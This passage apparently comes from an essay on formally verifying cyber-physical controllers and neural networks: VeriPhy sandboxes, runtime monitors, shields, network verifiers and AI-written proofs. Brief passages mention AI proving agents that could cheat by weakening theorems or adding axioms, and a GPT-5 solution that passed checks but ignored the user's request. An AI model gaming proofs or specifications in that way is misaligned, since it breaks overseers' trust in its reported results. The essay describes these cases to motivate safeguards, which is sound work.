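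3. VeriPhy writes the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. The compiler turns it into machine code, and proofs in HOL4 connect that code to the sandbox.

The final theorem is that the physical system is safe as long as the program reports no violation and doesn't run out of memory, and the sensors and motors behave as specified. It doesn't establish that the processor is fast enough. A late control cycle violates the plant monitor, so VeriPhy's program frees unused memory after every cycle to keep its timing predictable.

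The VeriPhy team tested the sandbox on a small robot that drove towards an obstacle from 75 cm away, at up to 25 cm/s. They made one controller deliberately faulty, so that it sped up near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short.

The verified model assumes that this robot can stop instantly, but the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. The team allowed for this by including a margin in the sensed distance. The sensor readings therefore include an assumption about the brakes that none of the proofs check.

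### Speed against compliance in a simulator

The waypoint study applied VeriPhy to a car in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics Bohrer and colleagues didn't write. The car drove three courses: a rectangle with medium turns, a course with tight turns, and a large clover with wide, fast curves. A "bang-bang" controller steered hard left or hard right. A smoother PD controller, tested at three speed settings, steered according to how far the car was from its intended position and direction. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The car could deviate from its ideal path by up to 1 m.

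The table shows how often the plant monitor failed, along with the average speed.

| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 36.8% at 4.3 m/s | 18.6% at 3.8 m/s | Did not finish |
| PD, slowest setting | 8.2% at 6.3 m/s | 4.0% at 4.0 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| PD, middle setting | 8.5% at 7.2 m/s | 6.8% at 4.4 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| PD, fastest setting | 14% at 12.6 m/s | 11% at 4.7 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
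| Human | 41.3% at 9.9 m/s | 21.1% at 9.7 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

The controller monitor failed much less often, between 0.1 and 4.7 per cent of the time. The controllers mostly made acceptable decisions, but the simulated car didn't move as the model predicted, because AirSim's physics is more complicated than the model's lines and arcs.

Driving faster made this worse. On the tight turns, the fastest PD setting was only about a fifth faster than the slowest, but its failure rate was nearly three times as high. Smoothness also mattered, since the bang-bang controller failed far more often than any PD setting even though it was the slowest on both courses it finished.

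The failure rate on the clover course was 66 per cent, so the theorem gave no guarantee for most of the drive. This result doesn't support Bohrer and colleagues' conclusion that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance in all three environments. The study reports no actual safety violations on any course, but for the clover this is mainly evidence from simulation, which the proof was supposed to improve on.

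Engineers could reduce the failures by allowing a larger tolerance, since the theorem holds for any value. The car could then stray further from its path, so whoever plans the route would have to leave more room around it. A more detailed model would also help, but the proof would be harder.

### What still has to be right

Even when every monitor passes, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, which includes the prover's core, the code that checks whether each proof step is valid. KeYmaera X's core had about 1,700 lines in 2017, while the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have about 12,000 lines, according to the VeriPhy team.

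KeYmaera X has a small core because it stores a finite list of concrete formulas as axioms and adapts them with one general substitution rule. *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Platzer, 2015) develops this design. Many other provers store rules as templates, and each template needs its own code to check when it applies.

That rule must exclude substitutions that would turn a true axiom into a false statement. One axiom states that a property holds of x after `x := f` exactly when it holds of f. If the property is "x equals 1" and f is 1, a faulty substitution could leave x in place where the axiom calls for f. It would then state that x equals 1 after `x := 1` exactly when x equals 1 beforehand, which is false if x starts at 2. KeYmaera X's substitution code has to reject such cases, but the same check covers all the axioms.

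Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved in both Isabelle and Rocq that dL's axioms and substitution rule are sound. They included features used in practice but missing from the earlier theory, such as variable renaming. They found a subtle soundness bug in the renaming code in KeYmaera X's small core that could have let a false theorem through. The developers then fixed it.

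These soundness proofs verify the logic but not KeYmaera X's code. They also assume that the team defined the meaning of dL formulas correctly, and they cover only some of the rules that KeYmaera X uses to split a proof into cases. The VeriPhy team later extended the Isabelle version and built a verified checker that rechecks proofs exported from KeYmaera X. Some of these proofs have around 200,000 steps. Checking them inside Isabelle would probably have taken days, but a compiled version of the checker took 6.5 seconds for the robot example. A bug in KeYmaera X's core would now go unnoticed only if it coincided with a bug in the checker or in Isabelle.

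However, the checker doesn't verify the proof's statements about real numbers, and its soundness theorem assumes they are all true. The VeriPhy team didn't use solvers that produce checkable proofs, because nobody had made them fast enough for large problems. This gap is substantial, since arithmetic took up most of the running time of the ground robot's orientation proof.

VeriPhy's trusted base also includes definitions translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL4 and a parser for the exported proofs. VeriPhy assumes without proof that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory.

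Sensors and motors are the hardest parts to remove from the trusted base. The plant monitor can catch a sensor whose readings jump around, but it can miss one that is consistently wrong. Suppose the car's position sensor always reads 3 m too high. When the car is 7 m from the wall, the sensor reads 10 m, so the controller picks −15 m/s and the controller monitor accepts it. Half a second later the car is half a metre past the wall, but the plant monitor detects no fault because the sensor reads 2.5 m, as the model predicts.

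## Can a learned controller be covered by such a proof?

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using thousands or even billions of numbers set by training. Nobody writes its driving rules, so a prover has no readable program to work through. But a theorem about a control envelope applies to every controller that stays inside the envelope, however it works. Researchers can keep a network inside by shielding, which removes unsafe choices while the machine runs, or use verification to show before deployment that the network never makes one.

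### Shielding

In the waypoint study, a rejected command always led to maximum braking, even if a gentler action would also have been safe. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, had already proposed a more flexible method called Justified Speculative Control. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying out actions and collecting rewards. Each control cycle works like this:

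1. A ModelPlex monitor checks whether the machine's last movement fits the verified model.
2. If it fits, the learner may choose any action that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action at all.

The last step is the "speculative" part, because once the physics no longer matches the model, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one action over another. As long as the model is accurate, though, the safety theorem covers the learner even during training, when it is still trying poor actions.

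Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simple simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the trained controller from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. They repeated the experiment with a disturbance that had a 5 per cent chance of shortening the gap between the cars.

| Training | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
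| With shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With shield, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without shield, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield prevented every crash in the undisturbed simulation, as the theorem predicts. But the shielded car lost the car ahead from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer say there were fewer such failures with the shield than without it, but their figures show over five times as many with it. Without the shield, most of those drives would probably have ended in crashes. The learner still has to find useful actions among those the envelope allows.

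The theorem doesn't cover the disturbed runs, so their low crash count is only an experimental result. With a 50 per cent chance of disturbance, the shielded car crashed from 41 starting states. A version that also rewarded the learner for returning to modelled behaviour crashed from 34.

### Shields that loosen with experience

A shield based on a cautious model can make a machine needlessly slow. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield become more permissive as the machine gathers measurements. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and nobody knows θ and φ exactly. The safety proof represents a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ as symbols.

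Suppose the strongest braking command is 6 m/s², and at first the engineers know only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.2. The guaranteed deceleration is then 0.7 × 6 − 0.2 = 4 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 m. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 5.3 m/s² and the distance falls to 37.7 m. The shield can use the shorter distance without a new safety proof.

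This flexibility requires additional proofs that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one and that each rule for calculating bounds from measurements is correct. The guarantee also becomes probabilistic, because a run of unlucky measurements could make the brakes look better than they are. In the train example, the guarantee depends on the measurement noise following a normal distribution with a known spread.

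### Verifying the network in advance

A shield has to run for as long as the machine does, and it needs at least one acceptable action to be available at all times. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to prove that a particular network doesn't need one. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes the loop invariant from a finished dL proof and the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives. The network has to satisfy this condition:

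```
for every state:
  if the invariant holds,
  then the controller monitor accepts the network's output
```

For the car that must not reach the wall, with g(p) as the velocity that the network picks at position p, this becomes:

```
for all p:   p > 0  →  p + T·g(p) > 0
```

If the condition is true, the network stays inside the envelope and the dL theorem covers it. The dL proof already accounts for the motion and the unlimited number of rounds, so the network verifier only has to analyse a single decision.

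Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Suppose a network has one such unit and computes g(p) = −max(0, 3p − 12), with T = 0.5 s. There are two cases:

- **Up to 4 m from the wall,** the unit outputs zero and the car stands still. The condition becomes p > 0, which is true.
- **Beyond 4 m,** the network picks 12 − 3p. The condition becomes 6 − 0.5p > 0, which is true only below 12 m.

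The network is therefore unsafe at every position from 12 m onwards. At 14 m it outputs a velocity of −30 m/s, and half a second later the car is 1 m past the wall. A thousand test drives starting within 10 m of the wall would not reveal this.

Each case is easy to check because the network is a straight-line formula within it. But a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with N. In practice, many cases never occur.

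Real conditions are also harder to verify because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, and ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, NCubeV, that approximates the curves with straight lines and sends the resulting queries to an existing verifier, nnenum. An exact solver then discards counterexamples that arose only from the approximation. NCubeV also avoids checking the same inputs repeatedly. For a set of aircraft networks, it generated about 19,000 queries, whereas a naive method could have generated up to 39 trillion.

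Those networks give collision-avoidance advice like the ACAS X table's, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each has six layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them against Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions, assuming that the other aircraft flies level and leaving out "clear of conflict" messages. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one example, the network advises a descent after the pilot has been told to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. A partial check in which the other aircraft climbs or descends also found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

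KeYmaera X doesn't check the network verifier's answers, so the verifier becomes part of the trusted base. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 58 results from one verifier, nnenum, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, had none. Only false claims of safety would undermine a proof, and the published count doesn't separate these from other errors. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

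### Two networks on a highway

Prebet and colleagues tried both shielding and verification on the highway car whose safety proof they had transferred to a neural-network controller. They trained their first network in highway-env, a driving simulator that came with the case study, and then tested it from 1,000 starting states that satisfied the invariant. In these tests, the car ahead braked hard, and the network's car could brake only with the minimum force in the specification.

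| Controller | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with a monitor and fallback | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with a shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The monitor braked whenever it rejected the network's choice. The shield instead picked the network's highest-ranked safe action, so it kept the speed constant in 6.3 per cent of time steps, which the monitored car never did. This flexibility made no difference to the reward in these runs.

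NCubeV checked the same network for two cars and found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. Each region came with a sample input that the team could use to start a simulation. They found 538 crashes with the simulator's usual traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

The team attributes these failures largely to the training. In highway-env, the other cars follow a model designed to study congestion, and they rarely brake suddenly. The network also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes. It therefore had little chance to learn how much distance it needed in an emergency.

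For a second network, they made 80 per cent of the starting states satisfy the invariant and gave cars a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also fixed the braking force at 5 m/s² and used only two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind braking cars.

Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from the sample inputs produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. The test runs had missed these failures, probably because their starting states rarely or never fell in the unsafe regions. A thousand runs without a crash are statistically compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to starting states drawn in the same way.

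The number of regions doesn't measure danger either, because a region can be large or tiny and the count depends on how the network's units divide up the inputs. The two counts also aren't comparable, because the second check covered two to five cars. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it covers every state in the invariant, including states the network might never reach. But the simulated crashes show that many of the regions contain real faults.

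Engineers can use such counterexamples to decide what to train on next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses the related problem of using verification to repair a controller.

### When "brake" means accelerate

Prebet and colleagues couldn't apply their theorem to the networks supplied with the case study, because the simulator didn't match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed to the target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates.

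The team therefore used a different configuration, in which the network controls acceleration directly. Even this was easy to get wrong, because the simulator is meant to take a minimum and a maximum acceleration but also accepts a list of the three intended values. Given the list, it ignores the third value and spaces its actions evenly between the first two.

The simulator's physics also departed from the dL model, so often that the check on the physics would have turned off the shield in most situations. The team replaced that check with one that tested whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They had to loosen the speed limits in the new check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The theorem covers the simulated car only where the simulator behaves like the model, so the zero crash rate is partly an experimental result, although the team calls the avoided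 crashes provable.

Some crashes happened while the car was already braking as hard as it could, even though the dL proof shows that braking keeps the car safe. The team found 181 of these in usual traffic and 40 behind braking cars. The cause was the simulator's time step. Many simulators move a car by its speed at the start of each step and only then reduce the speed, so a braking car travels slightly too far. For a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, the exact stopping distance is 40 m. With ten steps per second, the simulated distance is 41 m, and with a hundred it is 40.1 m. A car with 40.5 m of free road would crash only in the coarser simulation.

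When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, these false crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. They generally treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because they had a written specification to judge by. They acknowledge that other projects may not have one, and that the model may sometimes be wrong.

### How large a network can people verify?

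The networks in the latest competitions have from a few hundred to over a hundred million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted in training. The table gives examples from VNN-COMP 2026 and from *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) for Continuous and Hybrid Systems Plants* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competition for networks that control a physical system.

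| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million parameters | Slight changes to between one and all 150,528 input values don't change the label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 parameters | Ten rules hold over ranges of five inputs |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | The certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space |
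| Cruise control | Five layers of 20 units | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down |
| Steering and speed control | One layer of 500 units | The vehicle reaches a target region within 10 seconds |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in VNN-COMP's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that people can verify a car controller with 138 million parameters. The image properties concern tiny changes to one picture at a time, while the highway condition covers every combination of positions and speeds that the invariant allows. In 2024, the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified over such a wide range had 270 units, and they considered this close to the limit for properties of this kind. The competition does include networks with up to 67 million parameters and a property over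 their whole input range, but those have only two inputs, a special structure and many parameters equal to zero.

The controllers in the last two rows are small, and their guarantees cover only short periods. The cruise-control problem also assumes that the car's initial position is known to within a metre and its speed to within 0.2 m/s. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that tools that follow the network and the physics together can't extend such results indefinitely because their approximation errors accumulate from step to step. VerSAILLE avoids this problem, but someone has to supply the dL proof first.

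Large language models are far bigger than any network in these competitions. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest image classifier in the table. Most language models are transformers, but the transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced a standard component because transformers are hard to verify.

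VNN-COMP also includes chatbot safety problems, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden units then labels the sentence. The proofs cover only the classifier. They show that it gives the right label throughout a box containing the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards verifying large GPT models.

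Shielding has no comparable size limit, because the monitor checks only the chosen action. Even if a large language model chose the velocity of the car at the wall, the monitor would check the same three conditions.

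## Does AI that writes proofs remove the burden?

Language models can also write proofs. The prover checks these proofs like any others, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. If AI can write them cheaply, much of the work that the earlier sections measured in script lines and person-years could disappear.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and formalise the proofs, or rewrite them so that a prover can check them. For example, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026, and a formal version for the prover Lean was ready the next day, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

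Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Individual mathematicians can use similar tools. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how to verify one's own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

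Lean's approval applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the one people have in mind. Xena gives this example:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c, n:
  if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

A Lean statement that no natural numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous because the proof can succeed while the mistake goes unnoticed.

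For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code for a paper about Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture proves only a corollary from the paper. The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spheres. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

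Even reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof is less reassuring for a safety theorem, because many wrong models are easier to prove safe, like the car whose domain constraint kept it from crossing the line.

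### Proofs about software

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system built around an off-the-shelf Anthropic model. One AI agent splits a goal into lemmas and hands them to other agents, which can delegate further. Each agent works separately and returns a proof, a counterexample or a partial result. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

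An agent could cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a gap in the proof or adding a convenient axiom. EasyProver therefore freezes the theorem's statement before the agents start, and a separate program rejects any proof with gaps or unapproved axioms.

The table compares EasyProver with the best scores in two studies from earlier in 2026. The earlier scores count only proofs, while EasyProver's also count refutations, which are proofs that a goal is false.

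| Set of test problems | Earlier in 2026 | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: 189 small programs | 68.8% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri: 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% | 100% |
| CLEVER: 161 short functions | 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 that work in a newer version of Lean |
| NTP4VC: 600 goals from existing verification projects | 3.0% | 99.5% |

NTP4VC is probably the closest of the four to real systems code, and it shows the largest jump. EasyProver proved 588 of the NTP4VC goals and refuted nine. Refutations can reveal how many test problems are faulty. On VERINA, an earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 goals and refuted 23.

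Because these tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues generated harder ones. An AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, and a translator turned the solutions into Lean. The team kept the 2,045 programs whose Rust and Lean versions gave the same outputs on the test inputs. Another agent then wrote specifications for these programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each specification in a sample of 2,000 and proved 52.7 per cent of them.

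Translated programs are harder to verify because they are subject to the limits of real computers. To find the midpoint of two numbers, a program might add them and halve the sum. The mathematics is trivial, but an unsigned 32-bit number can't exceed about 4.3 billion, so the program fails on 3 billion and 2 billion. A proof has to rule out every such overflow. The success rate also varied with the kind of specification, from 84.1 per cent for claims about edge cases to 31.0 per cent for explicit contracts.

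EasyProver refuted none of the sampled specifications and left 943 unresolved. Some of those may be false and others merely hard to prove, but the result doesn't show which. The sample excluded specifications that random testing had already refuted. Proof therefore isn't yet easy for all code, even for short programs.

### Finding the guard without a language model

Some of the work on hybrid systems doesn't need a language model. The guard for the stopping car took some school physics and a little algebra. CESAR, a tool that Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) present in *CESAR*, works out the same guard automatically. The user supplies the actions, the physics and the safety condition, and leaves blanks for the rest. For a train at position p that has to stop before position e, the model looks like this:

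```
ctrl   =  (?(blank 1); a := A)  ∪  (?(blank 2); a := −B)
plant  =  t := 0;  p' = v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0

basic assumptions and (blank 3)  →  [(ctrl; plant)*]  p < e
```

CESAR starts with the third blank, which also serves as the invariant:

1. It treats the model as a game. The controller tries to stay safe, and its opponent decides when each control cycle ends. The states from which the controller can always win form the largest possible invariant. Because the game contains a loop, CESAR can't calculate these states directly.
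2. It makes the game harder by letting the controller pick only one action and keep it forever. Any state that is safe in the harder game is also safe in the original. If the train always brakes, the loop becomes one long braking motion with a simple solution. The result is e − p > v²/2B, so the train must have more than its stopping distance left.
3. It allows an action if one full cycle of it keeps the invariant true. Braking always does, and for acceleration the condition works out to the stopping car's guard.

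CESAR can also prove that no more permissive envelope exists for this train. Accelerating never helps a train that is running out of room, so no other control choice can keep the train safe when braking can't.

Sometimes one action isn't enough. In another example, a robot that moves at a constant speed and can only go left or down has to get round a corner in a corridor. Going left forever would take it into a dead end, so it has to turn down at the right moment. CESAR handles this by letting the controller switch actions a limited number of times. One switch is enough here, as long as the robot can't cross the width of the corridor in one control cycle.

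Arithmetic is again the main limit. Simplifying formulas early cut the time for one problem from over 20 minutes to 26 seconds, but larger models can still be too hard to solve. When a differential equation has no simple solution, CESAR relies on automatically generated invariants and may find an envelope that is more cautious than necessary.

### Language models that write KeYmaera X proofs

The 2026 study that mentioned the three-day coolant proof used GPT-5 to write KeYmaera X tactics. In March 2026, Kabra and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use language models with this kind of logic for hybrid systems. GPT-5 first describes who controls what in the model. It then writes a tactic, and KeYmaera X runs it and reports where it fails. GPT-5 summarises the lessons from earlier attempts before trying again. The system proved all five case studies with these summaries, but only two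 when given a full list of past attempts instead.

In one case study, a forest department has to keep a predator and its prey above minimum numbers. It can release animals but can't remove any, and it doesn't know how long it will have to wait between releases. The model has an equilibrium at which both populations stay constant, however long the wait. If the equilibrium is 400 prey and 50 predators, and the forest has 300 and 40, the department can release 100 prey and 10 predators to reach it. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line script that gives the numbers to release and applies a rarely used proof rule to show that the populations stay at equilibrium.

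Each model the system received already included the preconditions that make safety possible, and these can reveal much of the invariant. For example, the train's precondition requires it to have more than its stopping distance left. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed these conditions and had GPT-5 find them, along with the safe choices for the controller. KeYmaera X or the solver Z3 checked the results. This worked for four of the five models.

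The table shows the cost of the language model. Each entry covers four parallel attempts, which ended when one succeeded or the money ran out.

| Case study | Proof, first try | Proof, second try | Finding the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant coolant | $6.90, 47 min | $5.80, 40 min | Failed after $10.00 |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00, 44 min | $5.20, 31 min | $5.50, 41 min |
| Predators and prey | Failed after $12.00 | $3.60, 28 min | $2.80, 24 min |
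| Chemical reaction | $2.00, 17 min | $3.70, 32 min | $0.70, 7 min |
| Coupled oscillators | $3.30, 27 min | $5.50, 41 min | $0.70, 6 min |

Seven dollars is very little next to three days of an expert's time. But these are only five case studies, from a group that includes KeYmaera X's developers, so the evidence is thin. GPT-5 couldn't find the conditions for one of the five, the coolant system, which had taken the expert three days. Newer models than GPT-5 would probably do better.

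There is even less evidence from other provers. *HHLPy* (2022) mentions that Huerta y Munive and Struth used Isabelle to formalise solutions of linear differential equations, which are useful in control engineering. That work shows that Isabelle can express the mathematics, but it gives no success rate for AI-written proofs.

### Which mistakes a checker can catch

AI can safely guess at anything that a prover will check afterwards. Other parts of the job have no such check.

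| Work | If the AI gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Proof steps and tactics | The prover rejects the proof |
| Invariants and progress measures | At least one proof goal fails |
| Guards in the control envelope | An unsafe guard fails, but an overcautious one passes |
| Equations for the machine | The proof may succeed, though measurements can expose the mistake |
| The definition of "safe" | The proof may succeed, and somebody who knows what the machine is for has to notice |

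Kabra and colleagues' experiment includes a small example of the last problem. The user told GPT-5 in English which kind of solution to look for, such as restoring the equilibrium as soon as possible. When the team removed the planning step, GPT-5 found verified solutions for three case studies, but one wasn't the kind the user had asked for. It still passed the checks because the request wasn't part of the theorem.

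Language models can also write the equations. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested several on turning 20 undergraduate physics problems into hybrid-game models. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70 per cent, counting the best of five attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the older GPT-4o. For the six problems that no language model solved, the best attempts may have been right but were too complicated for the automatic check.

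One of their examples shows how easily such a model goes wrong. An object covers half its distance at speed v₀, then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. With speeds of 30, 10 and 20 m/s, its average speed is 20 m/s. A plausible model of this problem accepts any average speed, even 1,000 m/s, because it allows each phase to last zero seconds, and any average speed fits when distance and time are both zero. After the team fixed this, the model still didn't match the textbook solution, which depended on unstated assumptions that the distance wasn't zero and that the object moved forwards.

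Kabra and colleagues caught both problems by comparing the model with a known answer. For a new machine, nobody has the answer in advance. Engineers can check the equations by comparing the model's predictions with measurements from test runs, but this doesn't check whether they chose the right safety property.

### Does the burden move to the specification?

If proofs become easy to produce, the remaining work should mostly be deciding what to prove. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an audit of CLEVER, is the best test of this so far. Each CLEVER task describes a short function in English and has a hidden formal specification written by a human expert. An AI must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the expert's. It must then write the function and prove that the function meets the expert's specification.

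The auditors found errors in 80 of the 161 expert specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases, the expert had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list isn't empty, the function returns its largest number. Written with "and", it also requires that the list isn't empty, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

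Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the other flawed specifications. These proofs are valid, but they don't show that the programs match the English descriptions.

The table shows what happened when Claude first tried to prove its own specifications equivalent to the experts'.

| Outcome | Tasks |
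|---|---|
| Claude proved them equivalent | 59 |
| The expert's specification was wrong | 66 |
| Both were defensible readings of the description | 22 |
| Claude's specification was wrong | 9 |
| Both were wrong | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

Claude failed on 102 tasks, but the proof was the obstacle in only four of them. This is strong evidence that the difficulty has moved to the specification, at least for short functions.

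The results don't suggest that AI writes worse specifications than people do. Claude's specifications were wrong in ten tasks, but in only two after it received general guidelines. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Claude, because CLEVER's creators confirmed the experts' errors, while the verdicts on Claude's specifications came mainly from Claude, with the auditors inspecting them.

Claude's errors were mostly missing constraints. For instance, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in ascending order but not require it to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this specification. A missing constraint makes the proof easier, so a prover is unlikely to expose it.

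Ambiguous descriptions were harder to fix than errors. With the guidelines, the number of tasks where Claude and the expert chose different defensible readings rose from 22 to 31. The auditors then asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched the expert's. A more capable prover wouldn't help, because the intended reading isn't in the description. "The robot must not hit anyone" leaves open a similar choice between passive safety and passive friendly safety.

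Comparing two separately written specifications exposed far more errors than proving programs correct did. This comparison could be a useful check for other systems too, though it can miss mistakes that both specifications share. It can also pass only because no program can satisfy either specification, as happened in two CLEVER tasks.

Most tests of AI provers don't measure this part of the work. *P³* (2026) compares eight sets of verified-code problems, and only VERINA and CLEVER require the AI to write the specification. Near-perfect scores on the other six would be little evidence that AI can decide what to prove. The studies also count errors rather than hours, so they don't show how long people need to review a specification.

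### Measuring the burden in tokens

People who want to use proofs for AI security have asked researchers to publish the verification burden ratio for AI-written proofs. Effort can be measured in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. If an AI uses 20,000 tokens to write a program and run basic tests on it, and 300,000 to prove it correct, the ratio is 15.

Most published figures cover only the cost of the proof. Kabra and colleagues give dollar costs, but their language model started from finished hybrid-system models, so there is no programming cost to compare with the proof cost. Ganguly and colleagues measured the time and cost of their NTP4VC proofs, but the programs already existed. The CLEVER audit is more promising because Sosso and colleagues ran programming and proving as separate tasks and recorded tokens and costs. But its functions are so short that their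 ratio of proof cost to programming cost might not hold for larger programs.

The call for measurements also distinguishes one-off costs from recurring ones. A team pays once for the first proof and any reusable tactics, but it may have to pay for repairs whenever the system changes. To keep repairs rare, Kabra and colleagues told GPT-5 to break its proofs into explicit steps, so that they would still work after changes to KeYmaera X's automation. Even if every change to the coolant system required a new proof at $6.90, fifty changes would cost only $345. After each change, though, somebody would still have to check that the model described the real plant.

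Rechecking a large AI-written proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about 26 times as many as the seL4 proofs had in 2015. Xena reports that a computer ran out of memory trying to check it, and that the check worked only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

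## What would an AI safety case have to prove?

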